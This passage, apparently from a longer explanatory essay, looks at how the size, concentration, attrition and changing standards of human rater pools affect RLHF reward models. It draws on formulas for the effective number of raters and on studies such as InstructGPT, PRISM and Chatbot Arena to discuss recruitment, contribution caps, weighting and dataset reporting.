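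The supply of experts also depends on how hard it is for them to find other work. In August 2025 Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, had over 16% fewer advertisements than a year before, and each drew 26% more applications. The same year, Handshake launched a programme that connects its users with AI training jobs. Many of the people Dzieza interviewed had turned to this work after losing better jobs, in some cases to AI. They accept sudden cancellations because they have few alternatives. If hiring recovered, those with the most valuable skills would probably have the best reasons to leave, and developers could then lose raters they still need.

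The evidence so far from xAI, Google's suppliers and Mercor suggests that buyers were the main cause of the sudden losses, but it can't show how many raters also leave by choice. Mercor could do much to settle this by publishing, for each field, how many of the 30,000 people who worked in one week it offered work a month later, and how many of those accepted.

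## What does a thin or unequal pool do to a reward model?

Whether raters quit or a company stops hiring them, the developer trains its reward model on the judgments of those who remain. They may still supply hundreds of thousands of judgments. But two judgments by one person tend to be more alike than two by different people, because each rater has lasting tastes, such as a preference for short answers or a dislike of jokes. The developer therefore learns less about people in general from another judgment by the same rater than from one by someone new.

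### How much is one more judgment worth?

Suppose 100 raters supply 100,000 comparisons. Twenty of them do 80% of the work, at 4,000 comparisons each, and the other 80 supply 250 each. That is about as concentrated as Anthropic's early preference data. The sum of the squared shares is

20 × 0.04² + 80 × 0.0025² = 0.0325,

so the effective number of raters is 1 divided by 0.0325, or about 31.

Now suppose the developer wants to know how often people prefer cautious answers to blunt ones. Some of the variation in the judgments comes from differences between raters, since some like caution more than others. The rest comes from whatever makes a single rater's choices vary, such as the question, the wording of the answers or a lapse of attention. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the share of the variance that lies between raters, n the number of comparisons and Σp² the sum of the squared shares.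 The data then estimate the average preference as precisely as

1 / ((1 − ρ)/n + ρΣp²)

independent judgments, each from a different person.

The formula adds two sources of error. The first, (1 − ρ)/n, comes from variation within raters. It shrinks as the number of comparisons, n, grows, because chance differences between questions average out. The second, ρΣp², comes from having recruited these particular raters rather than others. It depends on how the raters divide the work but not on n, so more comparisons from the same people can't reduce it.

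If 5% of the variance lies between raters, the example gives

1 / (0.95/100,000 + 0.05 × 0.0325) ≈ 612.

A developer who treated all 100,000 comparisons as independent would expect an estimate near 50% to have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, but the true margin is about 4 points.

| Pool | Equivalent number of independent judgments |
|---|---|
| The example: 100 raters, 100,000 comparisons | 612 |
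| Same raters, 10,000 comparisons | 581 |
| Same raters, 1,000,000 comparisons | 615 |
| 200 raters, equally unequal, 100,000 comparisons | 1,217 |
| 100 raters who share 100,000 comparisons equally | 1,963 |

Paying the same raters to do ten times as much work adds the equivalent of only three independent judgments. Doubling the number of raters almost doubles the total number of independent judgments, and dividing the existing work equally among raters more than triples it.

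*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) describes a real dataset that hit this ceiling. Three people rated the emojis that AI models had produced for 290 sentences. Differences between the raters accounted for 22.1% of the variation in scores, and differences between the AI models for only 0.7%. With three raters, no number of extra sentences would have made the results reliable by the usual standard, but 27 raters could have made them reliable with the same 290 sentences. Dropping one rater moved Claude 3 Haiku from third place to first, and dropping a different one moved it to last.

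Comparisons can also resemble one another because they come from the same ranking. An InstructGPT rater who ranked one of nine answers last determined the outcome of eight of the 36 pairs with that one decision. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, learning quirks of the training examples that didn't help with new ones. Keeping the pairs from each ranking together during training solved the problem.

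### What the formula leaves out

The formula concerns averages, but a reward model must also learn to score a correct sum above a wrong one and a clear explanation above a muddled one. Raters mostly agree on these judgments, so ρ is close to zero and extra comparisons from the same people are nearly as useful as comparisons from new ones. The 100,000 comparisons also cover far more questions and answers than 612 could. A reward model trained on all of them would be much better overall than one trained on 612 independent judgments, but no better at capturing how much people in general like caution.

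Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that nobody has directly measured ρ, how strongly the judgments of RLHF raters cluster, so 5% is only an illustration. At 1%, the example pool would be equivalent to about 3,000 independent judgments, and at 20% about 150. The emoji ratings are a poor guide because they were scores, and a rater who marks everything harshly has a large effect on scores but none on a choice between two answers. *PEBS* (2026) warns that when raters use a 100-point scale differently, a reward model trained on their pooled scores fits an average rater who matches no actual person.

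The formula also assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people the developer cares about, and that the busiest raters have the same tastes as everyone else. Suppose the 20 busy raters in the example prefer the longer answer 65% of the time, while the other 80 have no preference about length. The pool then prefers longer answers 53% of the time if each person counts equally, but 62% if each comparison counts equally, as it normally does in reward models.

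That difference can grow during training. Under the standard reward model's formula, a 53% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.12 and a 62% preference to a gap of 0.49, so the busy raters have added 0.37 to the reward for length. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that in an idealised case, an addition of Δr to the score gap multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by

e^(Δr/λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. If λ is 0.2, an extra 0.37 makes the odds of a long answer over a short one about six times what they would otherwise have been. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, so the actual effect could be quite different, but it shows how a modest skew in the pool could become an obvious habit in the chatbot.

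Raters can also judge alike, especially if they work for the same supplier under the same rules. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 raters in groups of 200, where the judgments of people in the same group have a correlation of 0.1. If each rater makes one judgment, the 1,000 judgments are worth about 48 independent ones, although the effective number of raters is still 1,000.

### Do reward models work for people who didn't train them?

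In InstructGPT's test, reward models' accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the raters who produced the training data to 69.6% on other raters, although the formula suggests that a model trained on a narrow pool should predict outsiders' preferences poorly. An appendix to the InstructGPT paper appears to swap the two figures, but the main text identifies each figure and calls the change a small decrease, so it is almost certainly correct.

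The model's 69.6% accuracy is a good result, since pairs of contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. But the contractors it was tested on belonged to the same small team as those it was trained on. The team worked from the same instructions and asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three-quarters were under 35. The test can't show how well the model would predict the choices of retired people, or of people who had never read OpenAI's instructions.

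Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate set of raters from the same suppliers without screening them. These raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. That is reassuring, but the test was not demanding. The original raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, an improvement so large that raters with quite different tastes could easily have preferred it too.

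The loss can be much larger when people write the data. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets that crowdworkers wrote to test whether AI could understand language. One, OpenBookQA, contained 5,457 science questions by 84 people, and one person wrote 24% of them.

The researchers picked five different groups of five people who had each written only a few questions. For each group, they trained a language model called BERT on everyone else's questions and tested it on the group's. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than when they set aside the same number of questions at random. Each group had written only about 45 to 130 questions, so the size of each drop is uncertain, but the model did worse on all five.

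Geva and colleagues tested whether those people simply wrote harder questions. For each of the five most prolific writers in each dataset, they set aside the writer's questions, then moved 10 to 30% of them into the training data while keeping its total size the same. On OpenBookQA and a similar dataset, CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points. Accuracy would not have risen this way if the questions were just harder, so the model must have been learning the writers' habits. It could also identify CommonsenseQA's most prolific writers from their questions alone with considerable success.

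The third dataset, MNLI, had over 400,000 examples from 380 people, who shared the work more evenly. Adding a writer's examples made little difference there. Geva and colleagues suggest that the dataset's size and more even division of work explain this, though with only three datasets they couldn't tell which mattered more.

A rater who only picks between two answers puts far less of themselves into the data than a writer does, which may be why InstructGPT's reward models lost so little accuracy. But many raters also write. Anthropic's workers wrote the questions as well as judging the answers, and OpenAssistant's power users could do both. A reward model trained on such a pool could become good at scoring answers to the kinds of questions that a few very active people like to ask. A developer who tested it on more comparisons from the same people wouldn't notice if it did worse on other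 questions.

### Different pools, different labels

Having two pools judge the same answers is another way to test whether the choice of raters matters. Using the MultiPref dataset, Jha found that crowdworkers and experts preferred opposite answers in 9.2% of the comparisons where each group agreed internally. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref drew on 227 people, and its experts had graduate degrees in the relevant subject.

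Jha considers 9.2% a minimum, because comparisons on which each side is unanimous are probably easier. But the same reversals are only 2.5% of all 10,461 comparisons in the dataset. In most of the other comparisons, at least one side was split, so its verdict depends on the researcher's rule for breaking ties. The share of reversals ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule.

When two experts judged the same pair of answers, they gave different verdicts half of the time. If a developer replaces a large crowd with one expert per comparison, each verdict may therefore reflect that person's own opinion more than a view experts share.

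A second dataset, MT-Bench, produced a similar result. Its creators and a group of recruited experts both rated chatbots' answers to a set of test questions. Among 246 comparisons where each group agreed internally, the two groups gave different verdicts in 30.5% and named opposite winners in 8.5%. In MultiPref, crowdworkers and experts differed about as often when one AI model was much better than the other as when the two were evenly matched, so their disagreement did not come mainly from close contests.

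Jha's evidence about what a model inherits from its raters comes from AI judges, not reward models. Three openly available language models judged a sample of the MultiPref comparisons, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. This is possibly because their developers had trained them on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha didn't know where the training data came from and so couldn't test this. If this explanation is right, a rater pool's preferences could continue to affect how answers are judged after the pool is gone, because developers now use such models to judge answers in place of people.

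### Can more raters make a reward model worse?

Recruiting more raters improves an estimate of the average preference but also gives the reward model more conflicting choices to fit. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang et al., 2026) measured this by changing the number of raters while keeping the number of comparisons the same.

The raters were real people judging simulated robots. Each rater compared two short sequences of movement, such as a two-legged figure walking, and chose the better one. The researchers trained reward models on the labels of 10, 25, 50 or all 100 raters, then used each reward model to train a robot controller. The simulation's own scoring system measured how well the robot moved.

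The controllers got worse as the pool of raters grew. The biggest decline came with an advanced reward model that, like those used for chatbots, learned one set of scores for everybody. Yuan and colleagues compared it with a version that blended the results of four smaller scoring systems differently for each sequence. The two performed almost equally well with 10 raters. With 100, the blended version stayed close to its earlier level, averaging 84.3 on the simulation's scale, compared with 77.4 for the single model.

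This result doesn't show that developers should prefer ten raters to a hundred. The simulation scores movement against one fixed standard, so a rater who cares about something else can only lower the score. But a chatbot serves people who want different things, and a reward model fitted to ten of them may suit the rest badly. The larger pool probably also contained more careless labels, and the experiment couldn't separate these from real differences in taste.

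Still, the result suggests that a broad rater pool is not enough by itself. If half of the raters want a joke in the answer and half don't, a single reward model learns to give the joke almost no weight, which satisfies neither half. Ten raters who all like jokes would produce a clearer signal, but it would be wrong for half of the users. A developer who recruits widely needs a way to use the raters' differences, or much of the feedback it paid for will end up as noise.

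### Raters whose standards rise

Raters can change their judgments even if none of them leave the pool. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found this on Chatbot Arena, where voters can choose either answer, call a tie or vote that both answers are bad.

The researchers analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models, which were either dated versions that companies promise not to change or open models with a published fixed copy. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an overall average share of 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs that received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

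A shift toward harder questions from visitors seems to explain little of the increase. Adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions, and for the length of the conversation, reduced it only slightly, to 1.57 points a month. The increase also appeared on easy questions in English and in the periods between changes to the website.

Harsher people may also have replaced the original voters, which is how attrition could change a pool's standards. Newcomers did become stricter. For each month later that people arrived, their first vote on the same pair of answers was 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject both. But individual voters also became harsher. Among 24,508 voters whom the site had recorded over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. These figures are approximate because the site identifies voters by network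 address, so several people in one office could count as one voter.

Voters' preferences between the answers changed much less. In 2024, when 92% of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. It had fallen during 2023, but the data from that year cover far fewer votes and a small set of early models.

Voters' standards can rise without changing how they rank answers. Suppose a voter accepts any answer that scores at least 5 out of 10, and picks one they rate 6 over one they rate 4. A year later, after using better chatbots, the same voter expects at least a 7 and rejects both, but would still choose the first if forced to. Voters may instead have learned to spot more flaws, and the data can't separate this from higher expectations. Whatever the cause, the change seems to happen slowly, since meeting a strong model in one contest didn't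 make people harsher in the next.

Chen and colleagues could remove most of the drift because nearly all the models shared it. Their method had three steps.

1. They chose one unchanged model and set aside every contest in which it had taken part.

2. They used the remaining contests between unchanged models to estimate how much harsher voters had become by each month.

3. They subtracted that amount from the chosen model's own results.

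If rejections rose by 12 points on the chosen model's pairs and by 10 on the other pairs, for example, only the 2-point difference would be left to attribute to that model. The researchers repeated this for 18 models. Before the correction, "both are bad" votes on their contests rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse. After the correction, the average monthly rise was 0.19 points.

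How much rising standards harm a reward model depends on what raters record. Preference data should suffer little, because it records only which answer is better. Thumbs-downs and quality scores are more vulnerable, because an answer that earned approval in 2023 might not have earned it in 2024, so a developer who combines ratings from both years is mixing two standards. Neither keeping the same raters nor replacing them would have prevented this on Chatbot Arena. Correcting the drift isn't always right, because if users now expect more, a developer may want the reward model to reflect that.

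The same records help show how concentrated voting on the site is. The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes on unchanged pairs, far below the maximum of 63% implied by the site's earlier averages. Excluding these voters barely changed the trend, so a few disgruntled regulars didn't cause it.

### The case for a small, trained pool

A small team of raters has advantages. Ouyang and colleagues kept theirs small because it was easier to stay in close contact with a few people working full-time. When a difficult case came up, the researchers could explain how to handle it and expect everyone to follow that guidance.

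People are often inconsistent even with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters judged 75 pairs of answers a second time and preferred the same answer in only 68% of them. They repeated 73.9% of the choices where they had first called the preferred answer much better, but only 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Guessing would give about half. Some apparent disagreement between raters is therefore one person's uncertainty, which recruiting a wider range of people wouldn't reduce, though clearer instructions might.

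For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), fewer than 20 trained people, including some of the researchers, labelled about 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for roughly nine months to help build a set of reward models. In an earlier test, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small starting set brought almost no improvement, whereas adding carefully selected ones brought steady gains. This is good evidence that quality can matter more than quantity. The paper offers little evidence about how much the number of raters matters, because the largest gains came from a later stage of selection, after the trained team had finished its part.

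We can extend the formula for independent judgments to compare the benefit of careful raters with that of a larger pool. Suppose one pool has 30 raters who judge every comparison carefully, and another has 300 who judge carefully half the time and otherwise choose at random. The raters in each pool share the work equally, differences between raters account for 5% of the variance in careful judgments, and the developer knows how often the larger pool chooses at random.

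| Judgments that bear on the question | Value of 30 careful raters | Value of 300 half-careful raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 382 | 243 |
| 2,000 | 467 | 467 |
| 100,000 | 597 | 4,850 |

The values are again numbers of independent, careful judgments. Random choices roughly quadruple the error from variation within raters, but a developer can overcome that by collecting more data. Having ten times as many raters cuts the error from the choice of raters to a tenth, which extra data from the smaller pool can't do. The careful team is therefore better for questions that few comparisons address, such as an obscure point of tax law, and the larger pool is better for a matter of taste that affects nearly every comparison.

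This calculation assumes that careless choices are random. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters tended to err in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent ones, the average rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, and many majority verdicts changed. Random errors would have largely cancelled out. Adding more raters of the same kind wouldn't correct this bias, which strengthens the case for selecting and training raters. But removing inconsistent raters could also remove a group whose opinions differ from the rest, so a developer should check who was removed as well as how much more consistent the data became.

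Consistent raters can also be consistently wrong about what users want. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Someone who always reads it as informative will pass any test that repeats the same question. If a developer trains 30 people to read it that way, they will agree with one another more often, but a user who wants emotional support will still get facts instead.

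## What keeps a rater pool broad, and what can be corrected afterwards?

If people can take as many rating tasks as they like, the quickest and keenest will take most of them. A developer can prevent this by deciding in advance who should take part and how many tasks each person should do.

### Recruiting to a plan

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers through the research platform Prolific and asked each to hold six conversations with AI models and score the answers. The work took about 70 minutes and paid £9 an hour.

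Prolific's workers are concentrated in a few countries, so an open invitation would have produced a lopsided pool. Kirk and colleagues ran 33 separate recruitment studies, nearly all limited to one country each. They offered at most 100 places per country except in Britain and the United States, where they planned samples of 300 people each, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Only 7 of Portugal's 3,284 eligible workers took part, compared with 77 of New Zealand's 389.

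The limit of six conversations per person kept the work very evenly spread. Some analyses included only people who had completed three or six suitable conversations, which left 1,246 people and 6,669 conversations. This means 977 people must have supplied six conversations and 269 must have supplied three. The effective number of raters is therefore about 1,183, close to the head count.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, shows how hard it is to meet demographic targets over a longer project. The researchers gave a data company targets for age, gender, ethnicity and education in five countries. The company could usually invite the right people, but many didn't go on to rate. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the raters were men.

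The researchers then ran a second round of recruitment aimed at the groups they had missed. An earlier version of the dataset had 3,196 raters and the current one has 3,603. To balance age, gender and ethnicity, they still had to select a subset of 2,215 people, leaving out 39% of the pool. They could not balance education, partly because all raters had to know some English.

Kirk and colleagues also tested how a group's size and makeup affect its choice of model. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from their British and American samples, let each group choose its favourite of 21 AI models, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited other people less well. In the American sample, all-male groups chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by mixed groups of the same size.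 Groups of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better than representative groups for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't white. A developer who checks only average satisfaction could therefore miss the harm that a narrow pool does to a minority.

### Answers that differ

A broad pool is of little use if the answers raters compare are nearly the same. *Cultivating Pluralism* reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between answers that expressed different values. Their preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 AI models were given the same questions, their English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

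Developers usually produce the answers for raters by running a model several times. When the researchers did this, only 15% of sets of four answers included one that leaned towards traditional values such as religion and family ties. They then used one extra instruction to have a model write all four answers together and make them represent diverse values, which raised the figure to 60%.

It also made different tastes much easier to learn. Models fine-tuned on the more varied answers beat their original versions on the intended value in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons, while models fine-tuned on ordinary answers performed close to chance. An AI judge chose the preferred answers, so the experiment shows what a model could learn from people with clear and consistent values, but real raters would be less consistent.

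### Helping newcomers in

A recruitment plan can fill a pool once, but a continuing project also has to replace the people who leave. Wikipedia's Teahouse, a forum that opened in February 2012, is one of the best-tested attempts to keep newcomers. Experienced editors, called hosts, answer beginners' questions there politely.

*Tea & Sympathy* (Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues, 2013) describes the pilot. Hosts sent 7,339 invitations in three months, and 4.5% of them led to a visit. The researchers compared 252 visitors with 260 invited people who kept editing but never visited. By late November, the visitors had been active in an average of 7.6 weeks and the others in 5.4. Visitors had made an average of 389 edits, compared with 76 for the others, though a few extremely active people probably account for much of that gap. Since visitors chose to come, they may have been keener from the start.

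A later experiment dealt with that problem by comparing everyone who received an invitation, whether or not they visited, with newcomers who received none. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Teahouse retention analysis*, researchers chose 50 eligible newcomers at random each day for the uninvited group. Meta-Wiki's *Teahouse long term new editor retention* (2015) gives the first-round totals as 11,674 people invited and 3,092 not invited. All had made at least five edits within two days of registering.

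In the preliminary results, invited newcomers were over 10% more likely both to edit again three to four weeks after registering and to make at least five edits between two and six months after registering. Both results only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048 and p = 0.031), and the researchers had planned six such tests, so chance could have played a part. After a second round of data collection, *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention* (Morgan and Halfaker, 2018) reported that invitations improved short-term and long-term retention among both more and less active newcomers.

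A 10% increase is small in absolute terms. If 20% of uninvited newcomers stayed, about 22% of invited ones would. But if only 4.5% of invited people visited, as in the pilot, a visit would have to raise the chance of staying by about 44 percentage points to explain even that small difference. It seems more likely that the friendly message itself helped, or that more people visited than in the pilot.

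Instruction alone may not be enough to keep a rater pool broad. The Community Data Science Collective's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia* describes a randomised test of a tutorial in the form of a game. Newcomers loved it, but it didn't affect how much they contributed later.

Raters don't have to deal with hostile editors, so the Teahouse's exact benefit may not carry over. But they get stuck on software and unclear instructions, and a person who answers questions could help with both. Answering questions takes staff time. In the Teahouse pilot, about 21 hosts were active each week for every 34 new guests.

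Newcomers also need tasks to rate, and if experienced workers take new ones within minutes, a developer could reserve part of each batch for people who have rated fewer than, say, 50 comparisons. Some of those people will do poor work, so the developer has to pay for training and checks. Community Alignment's raters each completed ten practice tasks, and nearly a tenth of the tasks at that stage were attention tests in which only one of the four answers was relevant to the question. The project removed more than 350 people for failing its checks. Awards might encourage newcomers who pass to stay, as they did on the German Wikipedia, and a quality score like Aya's might discourage rushing.

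### What does a cap cost?

Reserving places for newcomers won't prevent a few regulars from doing most of the remaining work. A cap on each person's contributions will. Take the earlier example of 100 raters, of whom 20 supplied 4,000 comparisons each and 80 supplied 250 each. If the developer had capped everyone at 1,000, the busy raters would have supplied 20,000 comparisons in total and the others another 20,000. The sum of the squared shares would be

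20 × 0.025² + 80 × 0.00625² = 0.015625,

so the effective number of raters would be 64 instead of about 31. The dataset would contain 40,000 comparisons instead of 100,000.

A cap removes comparisons only from the most practised raters. On Zooniverse, the top contributors worked faster than others, so a cap may slow the remaining work. It may also lower quality if practice improves judgment. In a field with only one or two qualified people, a cap removes data that nobody else can supply. Capping the only contributor of Zulu examples to Aya without first finding another would have been a mistake.

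A low cap also means that the developer learns little about each rater. The median rater completed six conversations for PRISM and 26 for Community Alignment, so Community Alignment is more useful for teaching a chatbot to adapt to individuals. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of such personalisation, still used PRISM because few datasets link people's choices to detailed profiles.

If the developer sets the cap before collection starts, it can spend the money it saves on other people. 240 new raters could do the 60,000 comparisons at 250 each, which would raise the effective number to 250, but they would need training. If each comparison took 10 minutes and every newcomer first judged 100 practice comparisons, as WebGPT's contractors did, practice would add 4,000 hours to 10,000 hours of rating. Hiring 60 people to do 1,000 comparisons each would need only 1,000 hours of practice and still raise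 the effective number to 118.

### Giving busy raters less weight

A developer that already has all 100,000 comparisons can keep them but count the busy raters' judgments for less. During training, it multiplies each comparison's term in the average by a weight, for example 1 divided by the square root of the number of comparisons that rater supplied. Someone with 4,000 comparisons has supplied 16 times as many as someone with 250, but gets only four times the total weight. The cap of 1,000 produces the same ratio, so the effective number of raters, now calculated from shares of the weight, is again 64.

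The earlier formula for the number of equivalent independent judgments can take account of weights. If p is a rater's share of the total weight, m is the number of comparisons that rater supplied, and ρ is the share of variance between raters, the result is

1 / (ρΣp² + (1 − ρ)Σ(p²/m)).

The table applies it to a question on which tastes differ (ρ = 5%) and to one on which everyone shares an underlying standard (ρ = 0).

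| Method | Effective number of raters | Independent judgments, tastes differ | Independent judgments, same standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use everything equally | 31 | 612 | 100,000 |
| Cap at 1,000 | 64 | 1,242 | 40,000 |
| Square-root weights | 64 | 1,256 | 64,000 |
| Same total weight for every rater | 100 | 1,884 | 30,769 |
| Cap at 1,000 and add 240 raters | 250 | 4,773 | 100,000 |

Square-root weights work better than discarding data, although the advantage is tiny where tastes differ. Giving every rater the same total weight preserves more breadth, but it relies heavily on people who supplied few comparisons, so on questions of fact it wastes much of the busy raters' work. Where tastes differ, recruiting more people works far better than either weighting.

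A developer can also give more weight to raters from underrepresented groups. Suppose 100 raters contribute equally and only two of them are over 65, although 20% of users are. To match that share, each of those two needs 10% of the total weight. This corrects the age balance, but the effective number of raters falls from 100 to about 38, and two people represent a fifth of the users.

Weighting can't make a sample represent a group, such as people over 65, if nobody from that group took part. Kirk and colleagues had this problem when they tried to bring their British and American samples closer to the census. They could leave out people from overrepresented groups, which reduced the British sample from 283 to 243 and the American one from 297 to 230, but they had no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to add. Even after the adjustment, the British sample had too few people over 65 and the American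 one had too many white people.

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, tried a correction that doesn't require knowing who the raters are. Their method assumes that some choices express stronger preferences than others and learns how much this strength varies across a dataset. On PRISM, one version raised a small model's win rate against a baseline from 51% to 62%, and results improved across demographic groups. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the same version lowered the win rate from 69% to 58%. The method deals only with how strongly people prefer an answer, so it can't satisfy both a group that wants jokes and one that doesn't.

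### Testing on people left out of training

Comparisons chosen at random from the same dataset make a poor test of a reward model, because most of the raters who contributed many comparisons will also be in the training data. A fairer test leaves some raters' comparisons out of the training data, as Ouyang and colleagues did with InstructGPT's contractors.

In the 100-person example, the developer could set aside four busy raters and 16 others, who together supplied 20,000 comparisons. It would train a model on the other 80 people's comparisons, then test its accuracy on new comparisons from both groups. A large gap would suggest that the model had learned the tastes of particular people. To avoid losing a fifth of the data, the developer could rotate the groups, as in the InstructGPT test, and then train the final model on everyone's comparisons.

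The developer should calculate accuracy for each left-out rater before averaging; otherwise the four busy raters will determine the result. The same applies to groups. Imai and colleagues found that models trained on PRISM and Community Alignment tended to do worse for education groups with few raters, but an average over all comparisons hid this. Giving each group equal weight made the problem easier to see.

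Left-out raters still come from the same pool, as they did for InstructGPT, so the developer also needs some test raters from elsewhere.

### What should a dataset report?

Outsiders can check very little of this unless they know which comparisons came from the same person. PRISM labels each participant's ratings with a random identifier. Anthropic's public dataset has no information about who made each comparison, as Imai and colleagues point out, so nobody outside the company can calculate the dataset's effective number of raters or test a model on raters left out of its training data.

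Identifiers also help developers. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, but some people are generally faster than others. *ResponseRank* therefore compares response times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those by one rater. In simulations, this method needed 61 to 83% as much data as a standard reward model to reach the same accuracy.

The main drawback is the risk to privacy. PRISM includes conversations about religion, abortion and relationships, and only one of its participants lives in Iceland. Anyone who knew that this person had taken part could find everything they wrote. Kirk and colleagues forbid users of the data to identify people and will remove someone's data on request, but they acknowledge that a risk remains. A developer could reduce that risk by publishing the month of each rating instead of the exact time, and broad regions instead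 of countries.

Identifiers without dates can reveal concentration but not attrition. To let readers detect erosion, a dataset that grows over time should report:

- a random identifier for each rater and the month of each comparison, from which readers can calculate retention and the effective number of raters
- how many people the developer offered work each month and how many accepted
- the effective number of raters in each language and subject
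- all caps, weights, entry tests and removals, with the number of people each affected
- the dates of any changes to pay, instructions or software, and how successive groups of raters judged a fixed set of comparisons
- the reward model's accuracy on raters left out of training
- which judgments came from AI, as far as the developer knows
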